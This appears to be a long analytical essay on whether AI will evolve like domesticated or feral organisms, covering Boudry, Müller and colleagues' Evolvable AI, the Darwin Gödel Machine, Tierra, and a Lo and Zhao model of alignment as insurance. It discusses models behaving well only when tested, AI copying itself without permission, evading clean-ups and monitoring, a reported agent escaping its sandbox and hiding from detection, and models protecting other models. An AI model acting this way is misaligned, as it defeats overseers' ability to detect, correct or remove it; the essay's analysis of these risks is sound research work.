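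Users' preferences affected the outcome in two ways. Their ratings altered the model during training, which belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. The A/B tests then helped OpenAI decide which of two versions to copy to everyone, which is selection. Like the owner of the pointers, a user who clicked the thumbs-up was choosing a reply with no thought of altering the model.

Boudry could fairly count this as domestication working, since users complained and OpenAI reversed its decision within days. But the fault was easy to notice, and the reversal was easier because OpenAI still had the earlier version and ran the model on its own systems. Milder flattery that users enjoyed might have drawn no complaints. OpenAI also lists emotional over-reliance among its concerns about such behaviour. Users who had grown attached to a model might oppose its withdrawal, which would make the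 decision harder to reverse.

In response, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users would still be among the breeders, but a pleasant reply would count for less if they came to regret it.

### Selecting for the appearance of docility

Developers can select only for docility that they observe. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 80 behave well everywhere and 20 misbehave when it is advantageous. Fifteen of those 20 also misbehave during tests. If the company discards the 15, the share of misbehaving models falls from 20% to about 6%, but repeating the same tests will not remove the remaining five.

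Suppose the company instead retrains the 15, penalising the misbehaviour it sees. Ten become well behaved, and five learn to misbehave only outside tests. Misbehaving models now make up 10% of the total, half the original share, but the number that tests cannot catch has doubled from five to ten. This can happen without any model planning or wanting to deceive anyone.

Boudry and Friederich consider a version of the objection in which a clever, selfish AI works out what its developers are selecting for and pretends to be docile. They answer that this argument is close to circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to produce. For the process to count as Darwinian, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

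The reply works against the claim that natural selection will create selfishness from nothing, but not if the selfish behaviour has another source, such as imitation of human writing or the pursuit of an assigned goal. Boudry and Friederich grant that their argument does not rule out catastrophes caused by such behaviour, and remark that it would be "a small consolation" to the victims that natural selection was not to blame.

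Müller and colleagues say that models already show "deceptive competence" and, despite ordinary safety measures, keep hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour only in particular circumstances. Boudry objects that they give no reference for this, and again explains apparent deception largely as role-play. He adds that deception lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain any model they catch deceiving, and cites the writer Will Rinehart's observation that models have been scoring better on alignment tests. Boudry calls this "domestication working as advertised".

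Retraining can outweigh an advantage in copying, as in the example of loose and strict agents, but only if developers can tell which models to retrain. Better scores on alignment tests do not show that developers can tell, because the scores would also rise if models became better at recognising tests. Evidence has to come from situations that the models do not recognise as tests, or from methods that do not rely on observing behaviour.

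### When AI does the breeding

Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence increases. People and their livestock already make up more than 96% of mammal mass, and people deliberately control much of the livestock's breeding. An AI far more capable than people would have no reason to leave its successors to blind trial and error. It would probably go further than people have and design them itself, so its evolution would be no more blind than dog breeding.

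This may be a good reason to doubt that such systems would acquire an animal's instincts, but it doesn't give us any reason to expect people to stay in charge, because the foresight would belong to the AI. Dog breeders have long used foresight to produce the dogs they wanted. Butler's prediction that people would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man could come true without any blind selection.

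## What happens if AI systems copy themselves without permission

People can act as breeders only while they decide which systems reproduce. If AI systems copied themselves onto other computers, the ones best at spreading and avoiding removal would become more common, regardless of what people wanted. Hendrycks and his critics agree on this. Boudry, one of those critics, finds it plausible that some AI is bound to escape human control eventually, through an accident or a malicious release.

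*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve into humanity's successors. Its author, a biologist, objects that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. Natural selection can improve replication only when copies have heritable differences, which exact copying does not produce.

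Domestication can leave animals and plants poorly suited to the wild, yet many have established themselves there, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such cases. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still differ from wolves. They wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because people shaped their ancestors. A feral AI would likewise start with the dispositions its developers gave it, but it might not keep them for long. Retraining changes an AI much faster than breeding changes a dog, and in the model by Brennan and colleagues, retraining can undo earlier training in obedience.

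### The argument of *Evolvable AI*

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe an "ecosystem" scenario in which AI systems copy themselves without permission. They argue that selfish replication then "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. They also expect conflict with people over resources. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

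They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, partly because it can inherit acquired traits. A weightlifter's children don't inherit the muscles built by training, but an AI agent that learned a useful method could write it into its own code and pass it to all its copies. AI could also borrow ready-made code. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the paper compares this to bacteria, which can pick up resistance genes from other lineages, and to cancers, which reuse developmental programs that the body already has. A language model could go further by working out which ability it lacked and searching public code for it.

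Müller and colleagues think that the ability to evolve toward greater complexity may be a more critical milestone than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, but it alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. These cases show that a replicator can do great damage without intelligence. But the rabies virus evolved this ability over a long history of infecting mammals. An AI system with no such history would have to learn about human weaknesses another way, most obviously from the human writing in its training data.

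The paper's subtitle warns of a "major transition" in evolution, a term for rare changes such as the origin of DNA or of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) takes the risks seriously but doubts that current trends amount to such a transition, because growing complexity and cooperation between units also occur in ordinary evolution. Müller and colleagues themselves name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

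Their proposals aim to stop such a process before it starts:

- A person would have to approve any step by which an AI system deployed or hosted itself.
- Developers would record and review the origins of merged models and of adapters, small add-on files that change how a model behaves, much as a breeder keeps a pedigree.
- Routine tests for deception would make it costly for a system to deceive.

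They also recommend licensing, staged releases and audits. The HUN-REN Centre states the main demand more strongly, saying that central human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". That would be hard to reconcile with open models, which anyone can download and copy.

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) proposed something similar in *Robot Evolution* for robots that evolve physically. A single reproduction centre would build all new robots, limit how many it made each day, test them before release and have a switch to stop production. In case robots found another way to reproduce, designers could make every robot need an ingredient whose supply people controlled. Unlike robots, which need factories that inspectors can find, software needs only a suitable computer, so the nearest equivalent of the controlled ingredient would probably be access to computing power.

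### Parasites in a closed digital world

Müller and colleagues draw much of their evidence for the ecosystem scenario from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. In it, short computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray did not specify which programs to favour, so a program's fitness depended only on how well it copied itself among the others.

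Parasitic programs soon appeared in Tierra. They skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs, so they could reproduce only while hosts were nearby. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also emerged, and cheating programs invaded them. None of these programs understood anything, so Tierra supports the claim that exploitation can evolve without intelligence or intent.

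Tierra is weaker evidence about how AI would get into this situation. Ray built a world in which programs could already replicate and vary, and they never left it. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, removed one of these advantages by starting with random 32-byte programs, none written to replicate. Mutations and chance interactions between pairs of programs eventually produced some that copied themselves. Programs that solved a mathematical problem got more chances to interact with others, and the ability to solve it evolved together with self-replication.

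When Richards imposed metabolic constraints, programs became more likely to evolve a conditional stop. They halted early while the system was checking their answers, but skipped the halt and copied themselves when they encountered another program. A program can stop early and still give a correct answer, so this was not cheating. But selection can produce different behaviour inside and outside a test, even in programs far too small to represent the concept of a test. Developers who select AI systems by testing them could face the same problem.

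### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of the current techniques that Müller and colleagues see as moving toward an ecosystem scenario. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named it partly after an earlier idea, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent and repeats a cycle:

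1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High-scoring agents have a better chance, and so do agents with few offspring. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

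After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on one set of problems. In a separate run on another set, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without self-improvement or without the archive did worse. Only the software around the underlying language model evolved, such as its editing tools and the way it organised its work.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has heritable variation, and an agent's score affects how many descendants it leaves. Boudry still counts the process as breeding, because people chose the problems that determine the score and no agent reproduces in the wild. He likes a comparison, which he credits to the chatbot Claude, of the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and did not let them change the rules for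 choosing parents.

Other systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, from researchers at Cambridge, Nvidia and elsewhere, the evaluators evolve along with the agents, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *英伟达年度“最危险”论文！AI自繁衍代码，无限刷级进化* (2026). People still start such a system and can stop it, so it remains domesticated. But they have less control over which traits it selects for, and Boudry's argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on people setting the tests.

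### Why eradication can breed resistance

If AI systems were already replicating in the wild, trying to remove them could make the problem worse. Müller and colleagues compare this with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Any imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to evade it.

Suppose that a million copies of a feral AI are running and that 100 of them have a heritable trait that helps them hide. A clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones survive, so the hidden type's share of the population rises from 0.01% to nearly 5%. If both types grow back equally fast until there are a million copies again, a second clean-up leaves about 950 ordinary copies and 23,800 hidden ones, which raises the hidden type's share to 96%. After the population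 grows back again, a third clean-up removes only about half of all copies, compared with 99.9% in the first.

Repeated clean-ups of unauthorized copies would become less effective only if the copies differ in ways they pass on to their own copies, and if the population grows back between clean-ups. If all the copies were identical and the survivors had been lucky, the third clean-up would work as well as the first.

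The HUN-REN Centre's statement that control must be perfect goes too far for the same reason. A control succeeds if it removes copies faster than they reproduce. If each copy leaves an average of 0.8 successors a week, 1,000 copies will dwindle to less than one in 31 weeks. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and they did it without vaccinating everyone. The danger is that before the copies die out, a variant will arise that leaves more than one successor a week under the same controls. If it leaves an average of 1.2, a single copy would have about 285 descendants after 31 weeks.

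Bacteria have to wait for a lucky mutation, but they often get one because they are so numerous and reproduce so quickly. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) argues that AI could be harder to contain because it could design the change it needed and try something else if the first attempt failed. In the example, the hidden type would then not have to exist before the first clean-up, because survivors could invent it afterwards.

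Eiben and colleagues foresaw that evolving robots might likewise evade their controls. They thought robots were very unlikely to learn to reproduce outside the official centre, and more likely to escape monitoring by no longer reporting data about their own operation. Designers could partly prevent this with a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also warned against relying on safe goals built into the first robots, since later generations might lose them, so someone would have to check each new robot for those goals.

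### Computer viruses and replicators that plan

Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but he does not expect it to win. He considers computer viruses the closest existing analogue. Someone who writes a new virus gains a temporary advantage, and some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, but defenders update their software long before the virus has infected every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Boudry expects something similar with feral AI, with docile AI systems helping people hunt it down. He thinks it could threaten human existence only if a rogue system improved too fast for anyone to respond. He finds this very implausible because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

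A computer virus cannot study the software that detects it, so once defenders learn to recognise it, a person usually has to write a new version. An AI system that can plan could write new versions itself and test them privately against the defences. It could also spread slowly to avoid attention, or persuade people to protect it. From decades of experience with viruses, we know how defenders fare against human authors and simple programs, but we can infer much less about how they would fare against a program that does its own planning.

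A capable AI model needs far more memory and processing power than a small computer virus, so it has fewer places to run and is easier for defenders to notice. This protection weakens as smaller models become more capable. Defenders can also use AI that plans, and they would normally have more computing power than a system running on stolen resources.

Boudry hopes that docile AI will hunt down feral AI. This raises a problem that antivirus software never has, because the docile systems would need to be about as capable as the ones they pursued, and people would have to be able to trust them. University of California researchers have found that models sometimes act to preserve other models, so a docile system with that tendency might spare its target.

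Planning would also change the role of natural selection. A system pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to keep its copies faithful to that goal, and it could check them for errors. Selection would then have little variation to act on, and the outcome would depend on the system's goal and how well it planned. Boudry argues that selfish drives take a very long time to evolve, but that delay would not protect people from such a system, which could resist removal from the start because staying in operation would help it achieve its goal.

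Where selection does operate, many generations can pass quickly. Boudry refers to thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions in another. If a feral system copied itself once an hour, 1,000 generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years. In the clean-up example, two rounds of removal made the hidden type almost universal. A trait that helps a system evade one particular control could therefore spread long before anything like an animal's survival instinct evolved.

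### How close AI is to reproducing in the wild

Published evidence covers AI systems' ability to copy themselves better than it covers whether the copies would evolve. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues judged in *Evolvable AI* that RepliBench, a set of tests for abilities related to self-replication, could support experiments on self-copying agents, but that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. If so, no self-copying lineage existed in which heritable variation could build up.

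In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could make a working, separate copy of themselves when asked to, and that some did so without an explicit instruction. They defined a successful copy as one with the same functions as the original, so the experiment did not show heritable variation.

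By July 2026, Müller and colleagues were citing this result as evidence that current systems had already replicated themselves. They also cited a 2026 experiment in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there without permission. They acknowledged that such copying was "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argued that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

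OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems while pursuing an assigned objective, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (Underhill, 2026) also describes a breach by models during an internal security test. The intrusion was not part of an experiment on replication, and neither report describes a population of agents reproducing with heritable variation.

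A reader of Boudry's essay argued that the agents' efforts to avoid detection amounted to self-preservation and replication, and that the distinction between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The first claim is a stretch, because the agents were trying to complete a task and hiding helped them do it. But the incident counts against the assumption that AI will stay where its developers put it. Boudry's case that the Darwin Gödel Machine is safely domesticated depends partly on its sandbox, and OpenAI had described its own test environment as highly isolated.

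The Darwin Gödel Machine produces heritable variation, but people control its copying. The systems that Pan and colleagues tested could copy themselves, but the experiment did not require the copies to vary. A feral population would need both heritable variation and the ability to copy itself, in a place where nobody could easily switch it off. It would also need a steady supply of computing power, which people still provide.

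### The dispute over precaution

In a 2026 commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but called the estimate of how close it is "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. They noted that they and Hendrycks, who has practical experience in AI development, had come to the same conclusion that regulation is needed immediately. They argued that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

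Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. He argues that excessive fear of radiation held back nuclear power and so caused tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Several countries also suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, though Boudry says the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He grants that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may deserve different treatment. But he doubts that technical knowledge of AI is enough to judge the risk it poses, because whether a system has goals of its own is also a question for biology and psychology.

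This objection matters more for some measures than for others. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would sacrifice little because hardly any useful product needs to spread without permission. Absolute central control over all copying of AI would sacrifice much more, because it would probably end the free sharing of open models. Justifying such control therefore requires better evidence about how likely open models are to go feral.

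They also disagreed about an analogy with COVID-19. *Evolvable AI* had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching, a reference to the city where the disease was first identified. Boudry answered that the virus came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of evolution in the wild, whereas AI has none. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them and that their point was about prevention. They argued that scientists had known all the conceivable routes by which a new animal disease could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI would cause trouble. If he is right about that, the case for rules aimed at particular kinds of system is weaker, and the case for a general limit on self-replication is stronger.

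Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, responded to the original paper on 10 July. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say that regulators cannot enforce it without something to measure. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
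- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or merging itself;
- whether rewards, market success or evasion of controls select among the variants;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud computing.

Developers of high-impact agents would also keep records of each system's lineage. They could not release a system that acquired cloud computing on its own or deployed itself without supervision, and they would need to be able to revoke every variant.

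The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four properties, and its agents can run commands on a computer, though only inside a sandbox. The assessment would therefore flag it as capable of evolving, even though people control its reproduction. The flag is a useful early warning, but it does not measure how close a system is to escaping. The release rules come closer to measuring this because they concern whether people can still stop a system and withdraw its copies.

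Rana and Singh do not give a numerical threshold. Epidemiologists use one based on the average number of people each infected person infects. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of working copies each copy makes before someone removes it. If that number is below one, an outbreak dies out unless a better variant arises. Researchers could estimate the number in a sealed environment, but the estimate would hold only for the defences they tested and for systems that behaved the same way outside.

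## Whether dependence on people makes AI cooperative

An AI system that escaped human supervision would still need electricity, chips and repairs, and for now people supply all of these. Butler thought that such needs would lead machines to treat people kindly. But Lo and Zhao point out that an AI lineage can depend on people completely and still gain nothing over its rivals by helping them.

Suppose two AI lineages run on chips and power from the same suppliers. One spends 5% of its resources on improving public health, and the other spends everything on getting copied. People become healthier and richer, so they build more chip factories and power stations, which both lineages use. The helpful lineage spent resources on a benefit that its rival shares, so it grows more slowly and its share of the total shrinks. This would happen even if both would collapse without people.

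Plants of the bean family face a similar problem. They feed carbon to bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules on their roots and supply them with nitrogen. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* explains that several strains usually infect one plant, so one strain can take the plant's carbon and leave the others to spend energy supplying nitrogen. According to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, biologists have therefore predicted that the partnership would break down unless plants could detect which bacteria were helping and penalise the rest.

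### Helping people as insurance

In the model that Lo and Zhao published in November 2026, people can favour helpful AI in a similar way. The basic unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a standard model. The instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault or power failure can stop them all. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between about three months and a year. In each generation:

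1. A share f of the lineage's instances, the aligned share, provides a service to people. The others are self-directed, which means that they put all their resources into getting copied.
2. In an ordinary generation, an aligned instance leaves fewer copies than a self-directed one. The fraction it loses is c, the cost of alignment.
3. With probability p, a shock hits the whole lineage. People then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed instance with probability 1 − s. The targeting accuracy, s, is 1 if people never make a mistake and 1/2 if they ignore how instances behave.
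4. The lineage may also restore some instances itself. Its capacity to do so, divided by people's capacity, is k.

Each lineage inherits its value of f. If people help AI only by restoring it after shocks, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has this aligned share:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

Alignment works like insurance because it slows a lineage's growth in ordinary generations but benefits it after a shock. The term p/c represents this hedge, where p is the chance of a shock in each generation and c is the fraction by which alignment reduces growth in the others. If targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself, its long-run growth rate is a constant plus p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf), where f is the share of the lineage that is aligned. This rate is highest when f = p/c. If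 shocks occur in 2% of generations and alignment reduces growth by 5%, the best share is 40%.

As in the model by Brennan and colleagues, the lineage does best by dividing its instances between the two actions. With no aligned instances, it would die out at the first shock, and with all of them aligned, it would lose the 5% in every ordinary generation. With 40% aligned, it loses only 2%, and in the long run it grows about 1.2% more per generation than a fully aligned lineage.

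The middle term, leakage, covers cases where people restore self-directed instances by mistake, so those instances get people's help without earning it. The last term, substitution, reflects that a lineage has less reason to earn people's help if it can restore its own instances. The table shows how the terms add up when p is 0.02 and c is 0.05.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration, as a share of human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
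|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | 0% | 40% | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| 90% | 20% | 40% | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| 90% | 23% | 40% | 12% | 28% | 0% |

Alignment therefore disappears long before AI can look after itself as well as people can look after it. Selection also favours zero alignment when targeting accuracy is below about 78%, even if the lineage cannot restore itself at all.

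Restoration is a weak incentive because shocks are rare. People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding good conduct in ordinary generations, for example with money or computing power. If the reward is a fraction B of what an instance normally earns, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and a cost of 5% (c = 0.05), a reward of 6.25% is enough, however well the lineage can restore itself. But people then need something AI can use to make more copies, and they must keep giving it to the right systems, which puts them close to being breeders again.

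### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can make itself less dependent on people by spending resources on its own recovery. In the example with 90% accuracy, being aligned raises an instance's chance of being restored by people from 10% to 90%, but uses 5% of its resources. If spending the same 5% on backups would restore more than 80% of what people could, selection favours backups and no alignment. The change is abrupt because a lineage never gains by putting resources into the less productive form of insurance.

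Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount, each instance gets less as the number of instances grows, while its ability to restore itself stays the same. Suppose a lineage with 90% targeting has a self-restoration capacity equal to 5% of people's, which makes its favoured aligned share 22%. If the AI population grows fivefold, that figure of 5% rises to 25% and the favoured share falls to zero. This applies only to help that instances have to compete for, and not to help such as a software patch, which can repair every copy at once.

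People may also stop distinguishing helpful systems from unhelpful ones. Checking takes time and money, and people who never check also benefit from better AI. Lo and Zhao therefore describe accurate targeting as a public good. In their model, only some people inherit a tendency to target. If everyone benefits equally, those who target have fewer descendants, and both the tendency and alignment disappear. If those who target keep some of the benefit, the tendency can spread, but only once enough people have it to change how AI behaves.

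Treating the checking of AI as an inherited trait is odd, and governments can pay for it through taxes, as they do for food inspection. Free riding is still a problem, because a company that thoroughly audits its AI supplier pays the whole cost, while its competitors may get a better product from the same supplier.

### Whether the favoured share is enough

A lineage's best aligned share may still be bad for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the growth rate of the human population, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If the effects can grow without limit, people need an aligned share greater than:

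harm / (harm + benefit)

Here, harm is the effect of a unit of self-directed activity and benefit is the effect of a unit of aligned activity. If the two are equal, the aligned share must exceed 50%. The 3% in the example would be enough only if the harm were less than about a thirtieth of the benefit.

In the model, people die out if the share stays below this level and AI can outgrow them without their help. If AI cannot restore itself, people survive. As their numbers fall, they can restore less AI after each shock, so the AI population shrinks and does less damage. Butler's idea therefore holds only in part, since complete dependence stops AI from destroying people even when it does not make AI helpful.

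Between these cases, the outcome can depend on luck. People prevailed in 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations, which all had the same starting point and a fairly self-sufficient AI population. Early shocks helped people by slowing AI's growth while human capacity to restore it was still increasing.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters at random, assuming that AI could not restore itself and received no rewards in ordinary times. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% raised this share to 36.4%. These results suggest that rewards matter far more than rescue alone, although the percentages are not probabilities because Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration.

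### When people control copying

The model so far leaves out direct control, in which people limit the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. Moderate penalties can favor alignment, but severe ones can backfire. In one example, alignment reduces an instance's copies by 10%, reliably appearing aligned reduces them by 15%, and copying itself outside human channels reduces them by 20%. People misjudge one in ten of the instances that use neither of the last two strategies. Genuine alignment then spreads fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's copies. Above that range, aligned instances lose so many copies to mistaken penalties that reliably appearing aligned is the better strategy.

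Alignment that people establish through control may also erode when the control ends. If people then treat all systems alike, and fully aligned instances leave 5% fewer successors per generation than self-directed ones, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077) after 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

The decline is much slower if people continue to target their help. In three simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, even though selection was moving it toward 48%, 38% or 20%. The median time to get close to those levels ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. People could therefore mistake a slow decline for lasting success.

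### What the model leaves out

The slowness of these changes also points to a weakness in the model, because AI developers are unlikely to leave a lineage's behaviour alone for 600 training cycles. Their deliberate changes belong in the transmission term of the Price equation, which could easily outweigh such weak selection in either direction. The model is more informative about AI that people no longer retrain, or about cases where differences in fitness are large.

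Its results also depend on what counts as a generation, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge in a footnote. Halving the length of a generation would roughly halve the chance of a shock in each one, from 2% to 1%. If alignment still reduced each generation's copies by 5%, the hedge would fall from 40% to 20%. If that reduction also halved, the hedge would stay at 40%. Estimates of p and c must therefore use the same unit of time. Nobody has a record of shocks from which to estimate p.

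A more serious difficulty is the assumption that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently. Copies with the same weights may well respond identically to the same situation. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao work out the case where all the copies make the same choice in each generation. The lineage can then no longer spread its risk, so selection favours either full alignment or none. In the worked example with no self-restoration, the favoured share rises from 40% to 100% if targeting is perfect, but falls from 28% to zero if it is 90% accurate.

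The harm from self-directed AI is also an assumption. Instances in the model earn resources such as revenue, and a business normally earns revenue by selling something that customers want. An AI system that reinvested everything it earned could still benefit people, as many growing companies do. If self-directed AI did no harm, people would not need any aligned share to survive. The formula for the favoured share would stay the same, because it does not depend on how AI affects the human population.

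Finally, the model is about survival, not control. Both populations can grow without limit even after people have lost all influence over which AI systems get copied.

### Partners that need each other

Many species benefit each other, a relationship called mutualism, but two species can also need each other without both benefiting. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, model partners that cannot live apart. They point out that one or both may do worse than before the partnership began, which biologists sometimes call addictive symbiosis. For example, some plasmids, small rings of DNA inside bacteria, make their host cells dependent on them by carrying genes for both a poison and its antidote. A cell that loses the plasmid soon runs out of antidote and dies.

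In the model by Lynch and colleagues, the smaller partner, or symbiont, usually evolves to exploit its host. Exploitation is more likely when each host contains many symbionts, when symbionts move between hosts, and when they mutate or reproduce faster than the host. If symbionts pass only from a host to its offspring, the partners' interests can align, because a symbiont that harms its host also harms its descendants' only home. Even then, alignment fails if the host population is too small.

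AI compares badly on most of these points. Many copies can serve one person or company, developers can move them between users instantly, and Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations pass in each human one. Root bacteria also reproduce faster than their hosts. They can divide within hours, while the host plant takes months or years to reproduce, so cheats are much more likely to arise among the bacteria. Unlike plants, however, people do not have to wait for evolution to improve how they detect cheats.

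A long experiment in Michigan shows the partnership between clover and its root bacteria deteriorating. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) grew clover seedlings in a greenhouse with bacteria from either soil treated with nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years or untreated soil nearby. Clover's usual bacterial partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil. A plasmid associated with poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the root nodules of seedlings that received this soil. These seedlings benefited less from their bacteria, and the scarcity of good partners and the decline in partner quality each accounted for about half of the loss.

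Fertiliser gives plants another source of nitrogen, so it resembles substitution in the AI model. But here the host became less dependent, and the partners that served it got worse. The closest equivalent would be people who no longer needed AI services much and so stopped rewarding the systems that provided them well. The effect is also not universal. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes another field study in which crop management made little difference to the partnership, though the treatments also changed other features of the soil.

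Cooperation can begin without mutual benefit. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) reviews partnerships among microbes and concludes that many may have begun with a host exploiting its symbiont, with benefits to both evolving later. People's present relationship with AI looks more like that early exploitation than like a bargain between equals. This gives some support to Boudry and Friederich's emphasis on domestication, because people's power over AI, rather than its need for them, keeps it useful today.

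### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

If strict inheritance can align two partners' interests, people and AI might cooperate best by reproducing together. In some major evolutionary transitions, called transitions in individuality, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that selection acts on as a whole. The first complex cell formed this way from two microbes.

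Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people could set off such a transition with a simple law requiring everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Each pair of a person and a device would then have descendants and meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Rainey expects selection to make the partners more dependent on each other, until they stayed together without the law.

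Rainey describes a bacterial experiment that shows how selection imposed from outside can keep partners together. Each community contained two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every 48 hours, researchers discarded half the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain took over everywhere. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, which looked yellow, selection on whole communities overcame the green strain's advantage, and both strains were still present after 35 rounds. However, the researchers had to keep choosing, and the idea that the strains would eventually stay together without this selection rests on theory.

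Real AI products do not pass strictly from parent to child. A company can update millions of devices overnight, and in the model by Lynch and colleagues, this kind of movement between hosts favours exploitation. An assistant that served its maker at its user's expense could spread through such updates without any user having children. Rainey worries about a similar problem, in which a government or a religious group alters the inherited software for its own ends. People also reproduce so slowly that AI products would go through many generations of selection before human-AI pairs had gone through one.

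In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg imagine a different arrangement, in which a single AI system spread through society learns from people and increasingly shapes what they do, but does not reproduce. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners, careers and education, and in people's reliance on it for memory and decisions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

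These are signs of dependence, but a new individual in the evolutionary sense would also have to reproduce as a unit. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that Rainey's later work on the subject sets out conditions for such a transition but does not predict one. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that dependence and cooperation do not settle whether a new centre of control has emerged. For example, a driver who would be lost without a navigation system may still decide where to go.

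### Which partner keeps control

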